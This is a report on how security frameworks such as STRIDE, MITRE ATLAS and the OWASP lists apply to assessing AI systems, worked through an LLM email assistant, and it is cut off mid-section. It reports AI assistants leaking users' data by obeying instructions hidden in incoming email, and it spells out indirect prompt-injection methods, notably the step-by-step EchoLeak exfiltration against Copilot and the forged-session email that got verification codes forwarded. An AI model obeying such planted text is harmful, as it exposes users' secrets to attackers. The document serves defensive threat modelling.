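# Security frameworks in the risk assessment of AI systems: their uses and limits

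## What is a security framework, and what does it add to a risk assessment?

A security framework is a published structure for security work. It may be a set of threat categories, a catalogue of attacks, a ranked list of risks, a set of controls or a management process. Security teams have used frameworks on ordinary software for decades, and since about 2020 several organisations have written new ones for artificial intelligence or adapted existing ones. Frameworks that recur include STRIDE, from Microsoft, and ATT&CK and ATLAS, from MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government. The OWASP GenAI Security Project, an open community of security practitioners, publishes two lists of ten risks. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF).

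Security frameworks support risk assessment, in which an assessor examines a system, works out what could go wrong, judges how much it matters and recommends what to do about it.

### An assistant that reads email

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant built on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to respond to written input with text of its own. The assistant reads and summarises the user's inbox and drafts replies. It can also search old mail and send messages from the user's account.

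A *threat* is a way in which harm could come to this system or through it. An example is a stranger sending the user an email with white text on a white background that tells the assistant to find the latest password-reset message and forward it to an outside address. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that lets the threat succeed. One vulnerability here is that the model may follow text in an email as readily as a request from its user, and another is that the assistant can send mail without asking. A *control* prevents, detects or limits a threat, such as a confirmation click before any message leaves the account. *Risk* combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. If the chance is one in a hundred per year and the loss would be $500,000, the expected loss is $5,000 a year, though few assessors have figures that good and most use "high", "medium" or "low". The hidden text poses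 a small risk to a mailbox full of newsletters and a large one to a law firm's, even though the threat and vulnerabilities are the same.

(Not every threat needs an attacker. The assistant could also delete a year of invoices because its user asked it to tidy up.)

An analyst could assess this assistant without a framework by writing down whatever threats come to mind. Even if the list were excellent, nobody else could tell which of the missing threats the analyst had considered and dismissed, and which the analyst had never thought of. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) makes the same point about handwritten security rules, whose coverage is hard to justify when the selection of attacks and defences is implicit. A published list makes the selection explicit. The analyst answers every item, if only with "does not apply", and a second analyst can go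 through the same items and disagree. A good list will also include attacks the analyst had never heard of.

A security framework doesn't include the facts of a specific case, such as whether a particular email assistant can send mail, how many strangers write to its user, or what the inbox contains, so the assessor still has to judge likelihood and severity.

### Five kinds of framework

The kinds differ in the question they help an assessor to answer.

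Some frameworks provide threat categories, which help an analyst work out what can go wrong with a system. One example is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. The name stands for six categories: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action when no record can prove it), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining powers that nobody granted). Each violates a property that a system should have; tampering, for example, violates integrity. STRIDE has no submission process or version number, and its categories have not changed. They are abstract enough that a new attack seldom needs a new category, but this also means that the analyst has to think of the specific attack.

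MITRE's ATT&CK is a catalogue of attackers' behaviour with two main levels, tactics and techniques. A tactic is the attacker's aim at some stage of a break-in, such as getting in or stealing data, and a technique is a means to that aim. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a knowledge base built on real-world observations. It covered around 100 behaviours when it was first made public, according to Help Net Security's interview *MITRE ATT&CK project leader on why the framework remains vital*. Version 20, of 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). MITRE keeps separate matrices for mobile devices and industrial control systems.

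Anyone may propose an entry for ATT&CK, but MITRE tells contributors that it adds only techniques that have been observed in real operations and that no existing entry describes. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a slightly looser standard. It lists public threat intelligence and incident reports as the main sources, but says the team also uses published research into techniques close to what attackers commonly do, since attackers tend to adopt these quickly. Under either standard, an attack that its victims kept secret is unlikely to be added.

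ATLAS applies the same layout to attacks on AI systems. According to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide by the training company CyberDefenders, it started in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE built with Microsoft and others, and took its present name in 2021. Fourteen of its 16 tactics come from ATT&CK, because an intruder moving through a network towards a model behaves much like any other intruder. The two new tactics are AI Model Access, which covers how much access an attacker has to the model, from sending it queries to holding a copy of its parameters, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparation, such as training a stand-in model to practise on.

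MITRE accepts weaker evidence for ATLAS than for ATT&CK. It bases ATLAS on real attacks and also on realistic demonstrations by red teams, people who attack a system with its owner's permission (MITRE, 2023). Since September 2025, each technique has carried a maturity label (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" that a threat actor has used it in a real incident. An ATLAS entry may therefore describe a technique that no threat actor has used in a real incident, so an assessor who cites an entry should include its label. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that community members submit techniques and case studies, and that MITRE now publishes monthly. The details here come from release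 2026.07, which will soon be out of date.

**Ranked risk lists** help an organisation decide which risks to deal with first. OWASP published its first list for LLM applications in 2023. The current edition, of 3 August 2026, ranks prompt injection first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, as SC Media reports. The other seven risks are, in order, supply chain risks, data or model poisoning, unbounded consumption (runaway use of the model, often at its owner's expense), misinformation, the exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which many such applications store text for searching), and improper handling of the model's output. OWASP (2026) credits the work to hundreds of experts, whose judgement it considered alongside records of real incidents. The list has ten entries however many serious risks there are, so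 a new risk must either replace an existing entry or be included under one.

OWASP's other list, also in a 2026 edition, covers agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over several steps by using tools. Its entries include Agent Goal Hijack, Memory & Context Poisoning and Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, as indexed in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* from FINOS, a financial-industry software foundation. According to Respan, a software vendor, the LLM list applies while the model is a component inside an application, and the agentic list applies once the model has tools, memory between sessions and downstream consequences. The email assistant is a borderline case, for which OWASP advises reading both lists.

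**Control catalogues** list measures that an organisation could take. The best-known American example is NIST's Special Publication 800-53, which dates from 2005 and reached its fifth revision in 2020. For AI, the nearest equivalent is an annex to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) counts 38 controls in the annex, under nine objectives. Committees write these catalogues and add entries by agreement, without having to show that an attack took place.

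Controls are more useful when they are linked to attacks. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group at MITRE, maps a catalogue of cloud controls to the ATT&CK behaviours they mitigate. ATLAS has its own mitigations, and *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* expresses their link to techniques as a relation R ⊆ T × M, where T is the set of techniques and M is the set of mitigations. Each pair (t, m) in R means that mitigation m bears on technique t. An analyst who decides that t applies to the email assistant can look up every m paired with it. But the mitigations are deliberately independent of any technology, so someone must still specify what would count as evidence that the control exists in this assistant. Links can also be missing. MITRE copied the ATLAS entry for injection through outside material into D3FEND, its knowledge base of defensive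 measures, but the copy, named *Indirect*, had none of the links to digital artefacts that D3FEND uses to infer a defence.

**Management process** frameworks set out how an organisation should carry out this work and who is accountable for it. The NIST AI RMF does this through four functions. Govern sets policies and responsibilities, Map establishes what the system is for and whom it affects, Measure analyses the risks, and Manage acts on them. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, after drafts, public comments and workshops. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the process took 18 months and more than 240 organisations contributed. Use is voluntary. Version 1.0 is still current, but NIST is revising it. A companion profile for generative AI, released in July 2024, adds twelve risk areas and, by Dhiman's count, more than two hundred suggested actions.

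ISO/IEC 42001 covers similar topics, and an accredited body can certify that an organisation meets it, usually for three years with an annual audit. Dhiman stresses that the standard governs the organisation's processes and does not assess a particular system. A company could earn the certificate with a sound process for reviewing its AI products, but the certificate would not show whether its email assistant forwards password resets.

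Publishers also issue crosswalks, tables that match the items of one framework to those of others. Crosswalks save much duplicate work. In September, OWASP (2026) announced one that connects its guidance to established security, risk and compliance frameworks. Dhiman objects that crosswalks between the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the European Union's AI Act make the three look interchangeable, when the first is voluntary guidance, the second a certifiable standard and the third a binding law. The three also treat risk differently. Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk mainly because its intended purpose appears on a list drawn up in advance, whereas NIST expects the organisation to measure risk in context and to keep measuring it. Matched items can require different evidence even when their wording is the same.

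### One email, three entries

STRIDE, ATLAS and OWASP's LLM list each have an entry that covers the hidden text in the stranger's email, but the entries differ greatly in how specific they are.

| Framework | Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Elevation of privilege | Someone gains powers over a system that nobody granted |
| ATLAS | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | An attacker plants instructions in material the model takes in through another channel, such as a database or website, perhaps hidden from the user |
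| OWASP LLM list | Prompt Injection (LLM01:2026) | Input from an attacker or a legitimate user changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |

The STRIDE category would fit a stolen administrator's password just as well. It doesn't mention language models, so an analyst who has never heard of hidden instructions won't learn about them from it. The ATLAS entry describes only one route of attack. To describe the whole theft, an analyst would link it to AI Agent Tool Invocation, for the assistant's use of its mail tool, and to Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, for sending out the password reset. In release 2026.07, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) rates prompt injection as a whole "Realized" but the indirect form only "Demonstrated".

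OWASP's entry is broader than the ATLAS one because it also covers direct attacks and accidents by honest users. The email example also fits another entry on OWASP's list, excessive agency. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP traces excessive agency to three causes: too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. An assistant that couldn't send mail could still have read the stranger's instructions, but it could not have forwarded anything.

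### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its developer or user did not intend. The attack is old by the field's standards. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, told the security company ReversingLabs that prompt injection stood first in the original 2023 edition, which already separated direct from indirect injection. He was commenting on a demonstration by a research team, X-Labs, in which hidden instructions in an email altered an AI-written summary without the recipient noticing. Schneier, in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, quotes a study whose researchers demonstrated more elaborate attacks, in 14 scenarios against assistants built on Google's Gemini, using emails, calendar invitations and shared documents to carry the instructions.

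Conventional software is also vulnerable to injection attacks, but engineers largely know how to stop them. A database can receive a command with blanks in it, fix the command's structure, and only then fill in the blanks. If a customer's name contains a fragment of database code, the database still treats it as a name. A language model has no such step. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of forty emails as one long sequence, and produces a continuation of the whole. Developers label the parts, and AI companies train their models to give more weight to some labels than to others, but the labels only influence the model and can't guarantee how it will treat each part.

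This is difficult to handle with security methods developed for conventional software. Analysts usually draw a system as boxes joined by arrows and examine each trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass between parts that are trusted to different degrees. In the email assistant, one such boundary falls inside a single input, where the diagram doesn't show it. The usual checks also pass, because the stranger's email does come from the stranger, the assistant has logged in properly, and it has permission to send mail. Testing is harder too, because a model's output can vary from run to run. An email that fails nine times may succeed on the tenth, so a passed test is evidence of how often the attack works but doesn't show that the vulnerability is fixed.

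The older ideas are still useful. Security engineers have long called a program a "confused deputy" when a less privileged party tricks it into misusing its authority, and the email assistant is a fair example. An analyst using STRIDE will identify the attack under elevation of privilege, provided they have considered that the assistant may follow instructions in an incoming email.

Deceiving an AI system is more dangerous when the system has tools, because it can then take actions rather than just write a bad summary. An agent may also be able to do more than its list of tools suggests. According to MITRE's ATLAS entry on tool invocation, an agent may open an installed application through a special link, even if nobody gave it that application as a tool, and may bypass the usual confirmation in doing so. The confirmation click that looked like a sound control for the email assistant would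 then cover only one of the ways it could act. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP advises assuming that somebody will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and limiting what the model may do and what its outputs can reach.

### Coverage and completeness

Suppose an assessor writes a reasoned answer to each of the ten entries in the OWASP LLM list for the email assistant. The assessment then has full coverage of that list. Coverage is the share of a list's entries that the assessment addresses, so a reviewer (anyone who must decide whether to accept the assessment) can check it by counting.

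Let W be the set of all threats that matter to this assistant, whether or not any list contains them, and let F be the set the assessor has found. The assessment is complete if W ⊆ F. Nobody can check this by counting, because nobody knows every threat in W.

An assessment's coverage of a framework can change even when the assistant and its attackers stay the same. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April describe version 19 of ATT&CK, which had 222 enterprise techniques and split the Defense Evasion tactic into two. ATLAS release 2026.07 still had a single tactic of that name. An assessment that addressed all 222 ATT&CK techniques would have had full coverage until 13 October, but would have at most about 98 per cent against version 20, which has 227. Frameworks can also change for political reasons. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 tasked NIST with removing references to misinformation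 from the AI RMF, as a note at the head of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) now says. A year later, OWASP moved misinformation up from ninth place to seventh in its own list. These changes do not affect the harm to a user who misses a deadline because the email assistant invented a different one in a summary.

Coverage also depends on what counts as "addressing" an item, which might be a sentence in a report, a control on paper, or a control that someone has attacked and failed to break. Sundar (2026) points to a MITRE case study of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government ties to China, in which high coverage of ATT&CK techniques can hide gaps in how defenders have implemented their measures.

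Low coverage may be harmless. Much of ATT&CK concerns machines and accounts that the email assistant never interacts with, and an assessor who gives a reason for excluding those techniques does not weaken the assessment.

An assessor who has covered every item in a framework can call the assessment complete only if the framework lists every threat that matters to the system. Working through the list provides no evidence that it does, and publishers generally do not claim that it does. Tripwire, a security company, notes that MITRE explicitly does not intend ATT&CK to be an exhaustive list of attack vectors, and that it may therefore have critical gaps.

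STRIDE's categories are so broad that almost any attack falls under one of them, but an analyst can still miss attacks within a category. For example, an analyst can think of stolen administrator passwords, write a careful paragraph about them under elevation of privilege, and go on to the next system without considering the email.

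## How is an AI system's design analysed with these frameworks?

To apply these frameworks to a design, an analyst builds a *threat model*, a structured account of what a team is building, what can go wrong and what the team will do about it. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement of good practice summarised in Infosecurity Magazine, covers the same three points and adds a fourth, whether the team has done the job well enough. STRIDE, ATLAS and the OWASP lists mostly help the analyst work out what can go wrong. But the analyst can apply them only to a system that someone has described, and can easily miss threats to any part left out of the description.

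Suppose the company extends its email assistant. Besides reading and sending mail, the assistant now searches a store of company documents, keeps a long-term memory of the user's preferences and past tasks, and fetches web pages.

### Drawing the assistant

Analysts usually start with a data-flow diagram. It shows external entities (people and systems outside the team's control), processes, data stores, the data flows between them, and the trust boundaries those flows cross.

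The assistant has three external entities: its user, outside correspondents and websites. Its three data stores are the mailbox, the document store and the long-term memory. It has four processes: the language model, a mail tool, a web tool and a controller, an ordinary program that joins all the text into one prompt for the model and carries out the tool requests that come back. Sixteen data flows connect these elements:

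- The user sends requests to the controller and receives answers (2 flows).
- The controller sends prompts to the model and receives replies or tool requests (2).
- The controller sends commands to the mail tool and receives mail. The mail tool reads the mailbox and sends messages to outside correspondents, whose own messages arrive in the mailbox (5).
- The controller sends addresses to the web tool and receives pages. The web tool sends requests to websites and receives pages (4).
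- The controller reads the document store, and both reads and writes the memory (3).

It isn't obvious how to draw an AI model in a data-flow diagram. Nagaraja and Bahsi, in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, considered drawing theirs as a data store but chose a process. The choice matters because they follow a rule from Adam Shostack's 2014 textbook on threat modelling that determines which of the six STRIDE threats to consider for each kind of element. External entities get spoofing and repudiation. Data flows get tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, data stores get those three plus repudiation, and processes get all six. If a supplier had hosted the model, Nagaraja and Bahsi would have drawn it as an external entity, with impersonation and missing accountability as the main threats. A company that drew its email assistant as an external entity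 would not consider elevation of privilege for it, even though the assistant reads emails from strangers.

Under this rule the assistant's diagram produces 3×2 + 4×6 + 3×4 + 16×3 = 90 questions. The healthcare system, with 5 entities, 7 processes, 4 stores and 33 flows, produces 167. (Nagaraja and Bahsi had room to print their answers for only one element of each kind.)

The analyst also has to place the trust boundaries. One surrounds the company, and incoming mail and web pages cross it. A student exercise in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts another between an agent and each tool it calls. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adds boundaries between what the user wrote and what the system picks up while running, and between the memory of one task and memory that lasts across sessions. In the email assistant, both of these boundaries run through the controller,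 where the user's words and a stranger's end up in the same prompt. Microsoft's February 2026 guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, also treats prompt assembly as a security boundary.

Analysts tend to skip the components and flows inside a boundary. Nagaraja and Bahsi generally exclude such components from direct analysis, and their follow-up study, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), assumes that flows within a boundary are secure. If the analyst drew one boundary around the whole assistant, the flows from the mailbox through the mail tool to the controller would count as secure, even though a stranger's instructions take that route.

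### STRIDE, element by element

The table gives one answer for each question about the ten entities, processes and stores, and its last row groups the sixteen flows. The letters stand for spoofing (S), tampering (T), repudiation (R), information disclosure (I), denial of service (D) and elevation of privilege (E).

| Element | Threats |
|---|---|
| User (external entity) | S: a thief uses the user's open session. R: the user denies having asked for a message that the assistant sent. |
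| Outside correspondents (external entity) | S: a stranger's email imitates an earlier chat between user and assistant. R: a sender denies having planted instructions. |
| Websites (external entity) | S: a lookalike site replaces the real one. R: the owner changes a page after the visit and denies the old wording. |
| Controller (process) | S: another program gives the mail tool orders in the controller's name. T: a stranger's text alters the prompt. R: no log links an action to the text behind it. I: the prompt includes confidential files that the task doesn't need. D: one huge email thread fills the prompt. E: the controller carries out every tool request with the user's full rights. |
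| Language model (process) | S: a counterfeit update replaces the real model. T: hidden instructions change the output. R: nobody can reconstruct why the model requested an action. I: the output repeats secrets from the prompt. D: a planted text triggers endless output. E: a stranger gains the use of the user's tools. |
| Mail tool (process) | S: a message goes out in the user's name without the user's knowledge. T: an attacker alters the tool so that it copies every message elsewhere. R: the sent folder doesn't show whether a person or the assistant wrote a message. I: the tool sends secrets to an outside address. D: a flood of messages makes the mail provider block the account. E: the tool can open colleagues' mailboxes. |
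| Web tool (process) | S: a redirect leads from a trusted address to an attacker's page. T: an attacker changes the list of permitted sites. R: the log shows a visit but not whose request caused it. I: a web address includes stolen text. D: a page never finishes loading. E: an outsider reaches internal pages through the tool. |
| Mailbox (data store) | T: an intruder edits stored mail. R: no record shows who deleted a message. I: an intruder copies the mailbox. D: junk mail fills it. |
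| Document store (data store) | T: someone hides instructions in a shared file. R: the file's history doesn't name the editor. I: a search returns files that the user has no right to read. D: junk files crowd out useful results. |
| Long-term memory (data store) | T: text from one email becomes a standing instruction. R: no record shows where a memory came from. I: one client's details appear in a message to another. D: useless entries crowd out the rest. |
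| Sixteen data flows | T: someone alters the data on the way. I: someone reads it. D: someone blocks it. |

Much of this would apply to any mail program. The entries specific to AI are less familiar, but some have been demonstrated. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes a test in which a forged email was made to look like part of an earlier session, where the user had supposedly asked the assistant to forward any Google verification codes. The assistant found a live code in the inbox and forwarded it to the attacker.

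A STRIDE analysis need not produce a finding in every category. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) reports an audit of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. The auditors applied STRIDE at three trust boundaries and had findings in four of the six categories.

The hidden instructions from the stranger's email appear in several cells, and published threat models classify them differently. Nagaraja and Bahsi put indirect prompt injection under tampering, while the exercise in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* puts it under elevation of privilege. *Unravelling the attack surface of AI systems*, by the security company Sophos, lists prompt injection under both spoofing and tampering. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) puts a malicious email to an agent under tampering, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Together, the four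 works use every category except repudiation.

The category an analyst chooses for the attack matters because it also suggests a remedy. Tampering violates integrity, so an analyst who classifies the attack as tampering will think of cleaning the input. Elevation of privilege suggests reducing the assistant's privileges, and information disclosure suggests blocking the routes by which data could leave. An analyst who puts the attack in only one category may choose only one of these remedies.

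### Matching the findings and choosing controls

The analyst next looks up each serious finding in ATLAS and the OWASP lists, to use their advice and to check for anything the table lacks. The results for seven of the findings are as follows.

| Finding | STRIDE | ATLAS technique | OWASP entry | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger gains the use of the user's tools | E | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect; AI Agent Tool Invocation | Prompt injection; excessive agency | Keep strangers' text away from any model that can use tools |
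| The mail tool sends secrets to an outside address | I | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Sensitive information disclosure | The user confirms every new recipient |
| A web address includes stolen text | I | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, read broadly | Sensitive information disclosure | The web tool opens only approved sites |
| A search returns files that the user has no right to read | I | Data from AI Services | Sensitive information disclosure | The search applies the user's own permissions |
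| An attacker alters the mail tool | T | AI Agent Tool Poisoning | Supply chain risks | An engineer approves every change to a tool |
| Text from one email becomes a standing instruction | T | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Memory & Context Poisoning (agent list) | The user approves new memories, and each keeps a label of its source |
| No log links an action to the text behind it | R | None | None | Log prompts, their sources and all tool requests |

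ATLAS makes some of these threats more concrete. For the threat "an attacker alters the mail tool", MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* mentions changes to a tool's parameters or description, hidden logic and redirected output, and an engineer can check for each of these. MITRE's *Data from AI Services* describes the document-store problem from the attacker's side, with agents that can reach data their users cannot.

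The wording of an entry can also mislead. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* concerns tools "capable of performing write operations", such as sending mail or editing a document. An analyst who took this phrase literally would check the mail tool and skip the web tool, which only reads. However, the web tool can also send stolen text out if the text is included in a web address it requests.

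The lists don't match one another exactly either. Nagaraja and Bahsi compared OWASP's 2023 list with ATLAS and found that three of the ten risks had no direct equivalent there: insecure output handling, excessive agency and overreliance. They added the first two to their own list of attacks and excluded overreliance by assuming that the model's outputs are trustworthy. They also excluded poisoned training data, leaving it to the supplier's contract. Both exclusions are stated, so readers can disagree with them. A finding without a match can still be reported, as *LLM in the Middle* does when it lists a missing log as a threat with no OWASP entry.

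### One finding changes the design

Most of the controls in the table can be added to the existing design. But keeping strangers' text away from a model that can use tools requires changing the design, because one model currently does everything, including reading that text and using the tools.

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison writes that this kind of theft is possible when a system has access to private data, takes in malicious text, and has some way to send data out. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a set of tests for attacks on assistants with long-term memory, applies similar reasoning to a simulated email assistant. The tools that read the inbox are the entry points, and the tools that send, reply and forward are the exits. The attacker controls only the sender field, subject and body of an incoming email.

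An email assistant needs private data to be useful and can't refuse all mail from strangers, but the analyst can make sure that no single model has all three. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024) counts a model as a possible threat actor as well as an asset and a control. A model that reads untrusted data should be treated as acting for whoever wrote that data, so Brauchler recommends a "gatekeeper" that keeps a model from having untrusted data and trusted functions at the same time.

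For the email assistant, this means using two models. A *reader* receives one outside email or web page at a time. It has no tools, no memory and no access to other mail. A *sender* receives the user's request and can search documents and send messages, but never receives outside text. Only a short form passes between them, and the controller checks it with ordinary code.

Suppose the user writes, "Accept the earliest time Dana offers." The reader extracts a list of times from Dana's email. The controller rejects anything that isn't a date and a time, and the sender writes the acceptance. If the email also contains an instruction to forward password resets, the reader may well follow it, but the reader has no mail tool and the form has no field for the request. Summaries go to the user's screen without passing through the sender.

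The split leaves some threats in place. A dishonest email can still produce a wrong date or a false summary. Shared files and old memories can also contain a stranger's text, so the controller has to track where text came from and route strangers' text through the reader. The assistant also becomes less useful. It can't send a reply that answers Dana's three questions in detail, because the part that sends replies never sees the questions. The reader could draft one, but the user would have to send it. Every extra field in the form restores some usefulness but gives an attacker slightly more opportunity. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* lists the general drawbacks of such measures as extra complexity, slower responses, and the work of logging, review and human approval.

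### EchoLeak as a test

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the company Aim Security, told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their mail, files and chats. They called it EchoLeak, and its number in the public register of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the attack from the discoverers' side. It went as follows:

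1. The attacker emails an employee. The text contains instructions, but addresses them to the employee and never mentions AI, so Microsoft's filter for injected prompts lets it through.
2. The email is very long and repeats the instructions under many headings, such as staff onboarding and leave of absence. Copilot is then more likely to retrieve part of it when the employee asks about any of these subjects.
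3. Copilot places the email in the same prompt as internal material. The instructions ask for the most sensitive item in that material, written into a web address.
4. Copilot's answer includes an image at that address. Microsoft removes outside links from answers, but its filter misses a notation in which the address stands on a separate line.
5. The employee's browser loads images automatically, though only from approved domains. The attacker routes the request through a Microsoft Teams service that is on the approved list and fetches any address it receives. The secret arrives at the attacker's server.

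The email also asked its "recipient" never to refer to it, for compliance reasons, so Copilot did not cite it as a source. The employee did not have to click anything. Microsoft finished the repair in May 2025, a month before the flaw became public, according to the case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026).

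The table for the email assistant would have predicted at least part of this. It lists the planted instructions, under both tampering and elevation of privilege, and the model's output repeating secrets from the prompt. It also partly covers the missing citation, since nothing links the answer to the email behind it.

Step 3 doesn't fit neatly into any one category. Copilot and the employee were both allowed to read the email and the files, and the harm came from combining them in one prompt. The closest entry in the table is the controller's information disclosure, "confidential files that the task doesn't need", but answering the employee's question may well have required the files. Ravia calls this kind of confused deputy an "LLM scope violation".

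The table misses steps 4 and 5 because the diagram doesn't show that the user's screen is itself a program that sends requests to the internet. The diagram ends with the answer flowing from the controller to the user. A careful analyst would ask whether someone could read the answer in transit, note that the connection is encrypted, and go on to the next flow. Adding the screen as a process, with one flow to the web, adds nine questions, including whether that flow could disclose information. The table also has no entries for the safeguards that failed. An analyst can apply STRIDE to a filter as readily as to a mail tool, but only if the filter is in the diagram.

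The table does cover how data leaked in a related flaw, ShadowLeak, in its information disclosure entry for the web tool. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes this flaw, in which hidden instructions in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent visit a web address that contained data from the user's inbox. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the theft might leave no trace in the user's browser or on their company's machines.

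The two-model design would have stopped EchoLeak at step 3, provided the company kept to the rule of one outside email at a time, because the reader would have had access only to the attacker's own message. If the company relaxed the rule so that the reader could answer questions across the whole inbox, an attacker could again steal data through the screen.

This test favours the table, since anyone who writes one today has heard of EchoLeak. An analyst in January 2025 could still have known the pattern from published cases. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw, found in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link that the user had to click. Willison writes that similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen products. The knowledge needed to complete the diagram came from such incidents, not from STRIDE.

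Reddy and Gujral match every step of EchoLeak to an entry in OWASP's 2023 list and to controls in NIST's catalogue. But they did this when the whole attack was already known, which is much easier than finding the steps in advance. They worked from public data and did not reproduce the attack, so their judgements of which defences would have stopped it are reasoned estimates. They think a strict list of permitted image sources would have prevented the leak, but labelling outside text in the prompt would not have been enough.

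Ravia matches the attack to three OWASP entries and considers prompt injection the best fit, but argues that such entries are too broad to defend against. He compares them to "buffer overflow", an old name for a family of memory errors. Engineers had to name one member of that family, the stack overflow, before they could build the specific check that now stops most attacks of that type.

### Does STRIDE suit AI?

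Defenders of STRIDE point out that AI attacks fit its categories. Sophos classes poisoned training data as tampering, and copying a model through many careful queries as information disclosure. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, from the security consultancy Bishop Fox, agrees for simple designs. Its example is a travel assistant that only looks up approved vendors and staff profiles in an internal database. The threats would hardly change if an ordinary program replaced the AI.

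Bishop Fox no longer treats STRIDE as sufficient on its own once the travel assistant can buy flights from outside vendors and use the company's approval system. STRIDE assumes that each component has a fixed role, but an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. It may be a trusted insider to one component and a hostile outsider to another. For such designs Bishop Fox adds MAESTRO, a framework by the researcher Ken Huang that divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the other agents around it.

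This objection seems right about the diagram but weaker against the categories. STRIDE already applies all six of its threat categories to a process, so drawing the agent as a data store as well adds no new one. The extra roles help because they lead to better questions within the same categories, above all whose wishes the model is carrying out when it reads a given email. An analyst can ask that within STRIDE, and Bishop Fox itself classifies an agent's excessive access to the approval database under both MAESTRO's fourth layer and STRIDE's tampering category.

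Critics also say that STRIDE assumes repeatable behaviour. The article in Infosecurity Magazine argues that security properties are deterministic while a model's outputs are not, so an assessor can offer only statistical assurance. Microsoft's February guidance starts from the same problem. It doesn't mention STRIDE, which Microsoft invented, and mainly covers what to do with threats once an analyst has found them. Microsoft rejects the usual practice of ranking threats by impact multiplied by likelihood, because rare failures can happen often in a worldwide product. A one-in-a-million failure would occur 3,000 times a day in a service that handled three billion emails a day. Microsoft would therefore prioritise threats by impact and use likelihood to choose the response, with human review for rare failures and automatic controls for frequent ones.

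(Strictly, the multiplication isn't at fault here. An assessor who used the likelihood per day instead of per email would get a large number and rank the threat accordingly.)

Variable output affects how the assessor rates and tests a threat more than it affects whether STRIDE helps to find it. Microsoft and OWASP both advise limiting the damage from failures that defences don't stop, which is the reasoning behind the two-model design.

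In *ASTRIDE*, Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025) add a seventh category to STRIDE, A, for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe tool use, which they argue traditional frameworks do not capture effectively. To automate the analysis, they trained models that read diagrams, using about 1,200 automatically generated examples whose labels already included AI-specific threats. If the models reproduce these labels, that shows software can learn the new category, but not that an analyst using plain STRIDE would have missed the attacks.

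Shostack, whose textbook supplied the element-by-element rule, takes a position between the two camps. In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) keeps STRIDE for the whole system and adds a list of eight threats for the parts that use a language model, including prompt injection, hallucination and over-reliance. He intends the list to help analysts find specific threats, and warns that a threat may not fit into a single category. The treatment of prompt injection supports his view, since four works all identified it but placed it under five different STRIDE categories between them.

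So a seventh letter or a second list is useful mainly as a reminder for analysts who would not otherwise think of hidden instructions. Finding out how many hidden instructions they would miss without the reminder requires experiments with analysts.

### From 80% to 15%

One experiment appears to show that an adapted STRIDE makes a system safer. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, May 2026) redefines each STRIDE category for AI. For example, tampering becomes the poisoning of data or models, and elevation of privilege becomes the bypassing of a model's safety training. The paper uses these categories in a six-phase assessment, from defining the scope to reporting, and tries it on a chatbot in a sandbox. The chatbot ran on Llama-3-8b, a small open model, answered questions about a fictional company's products, and took in customers' emails.

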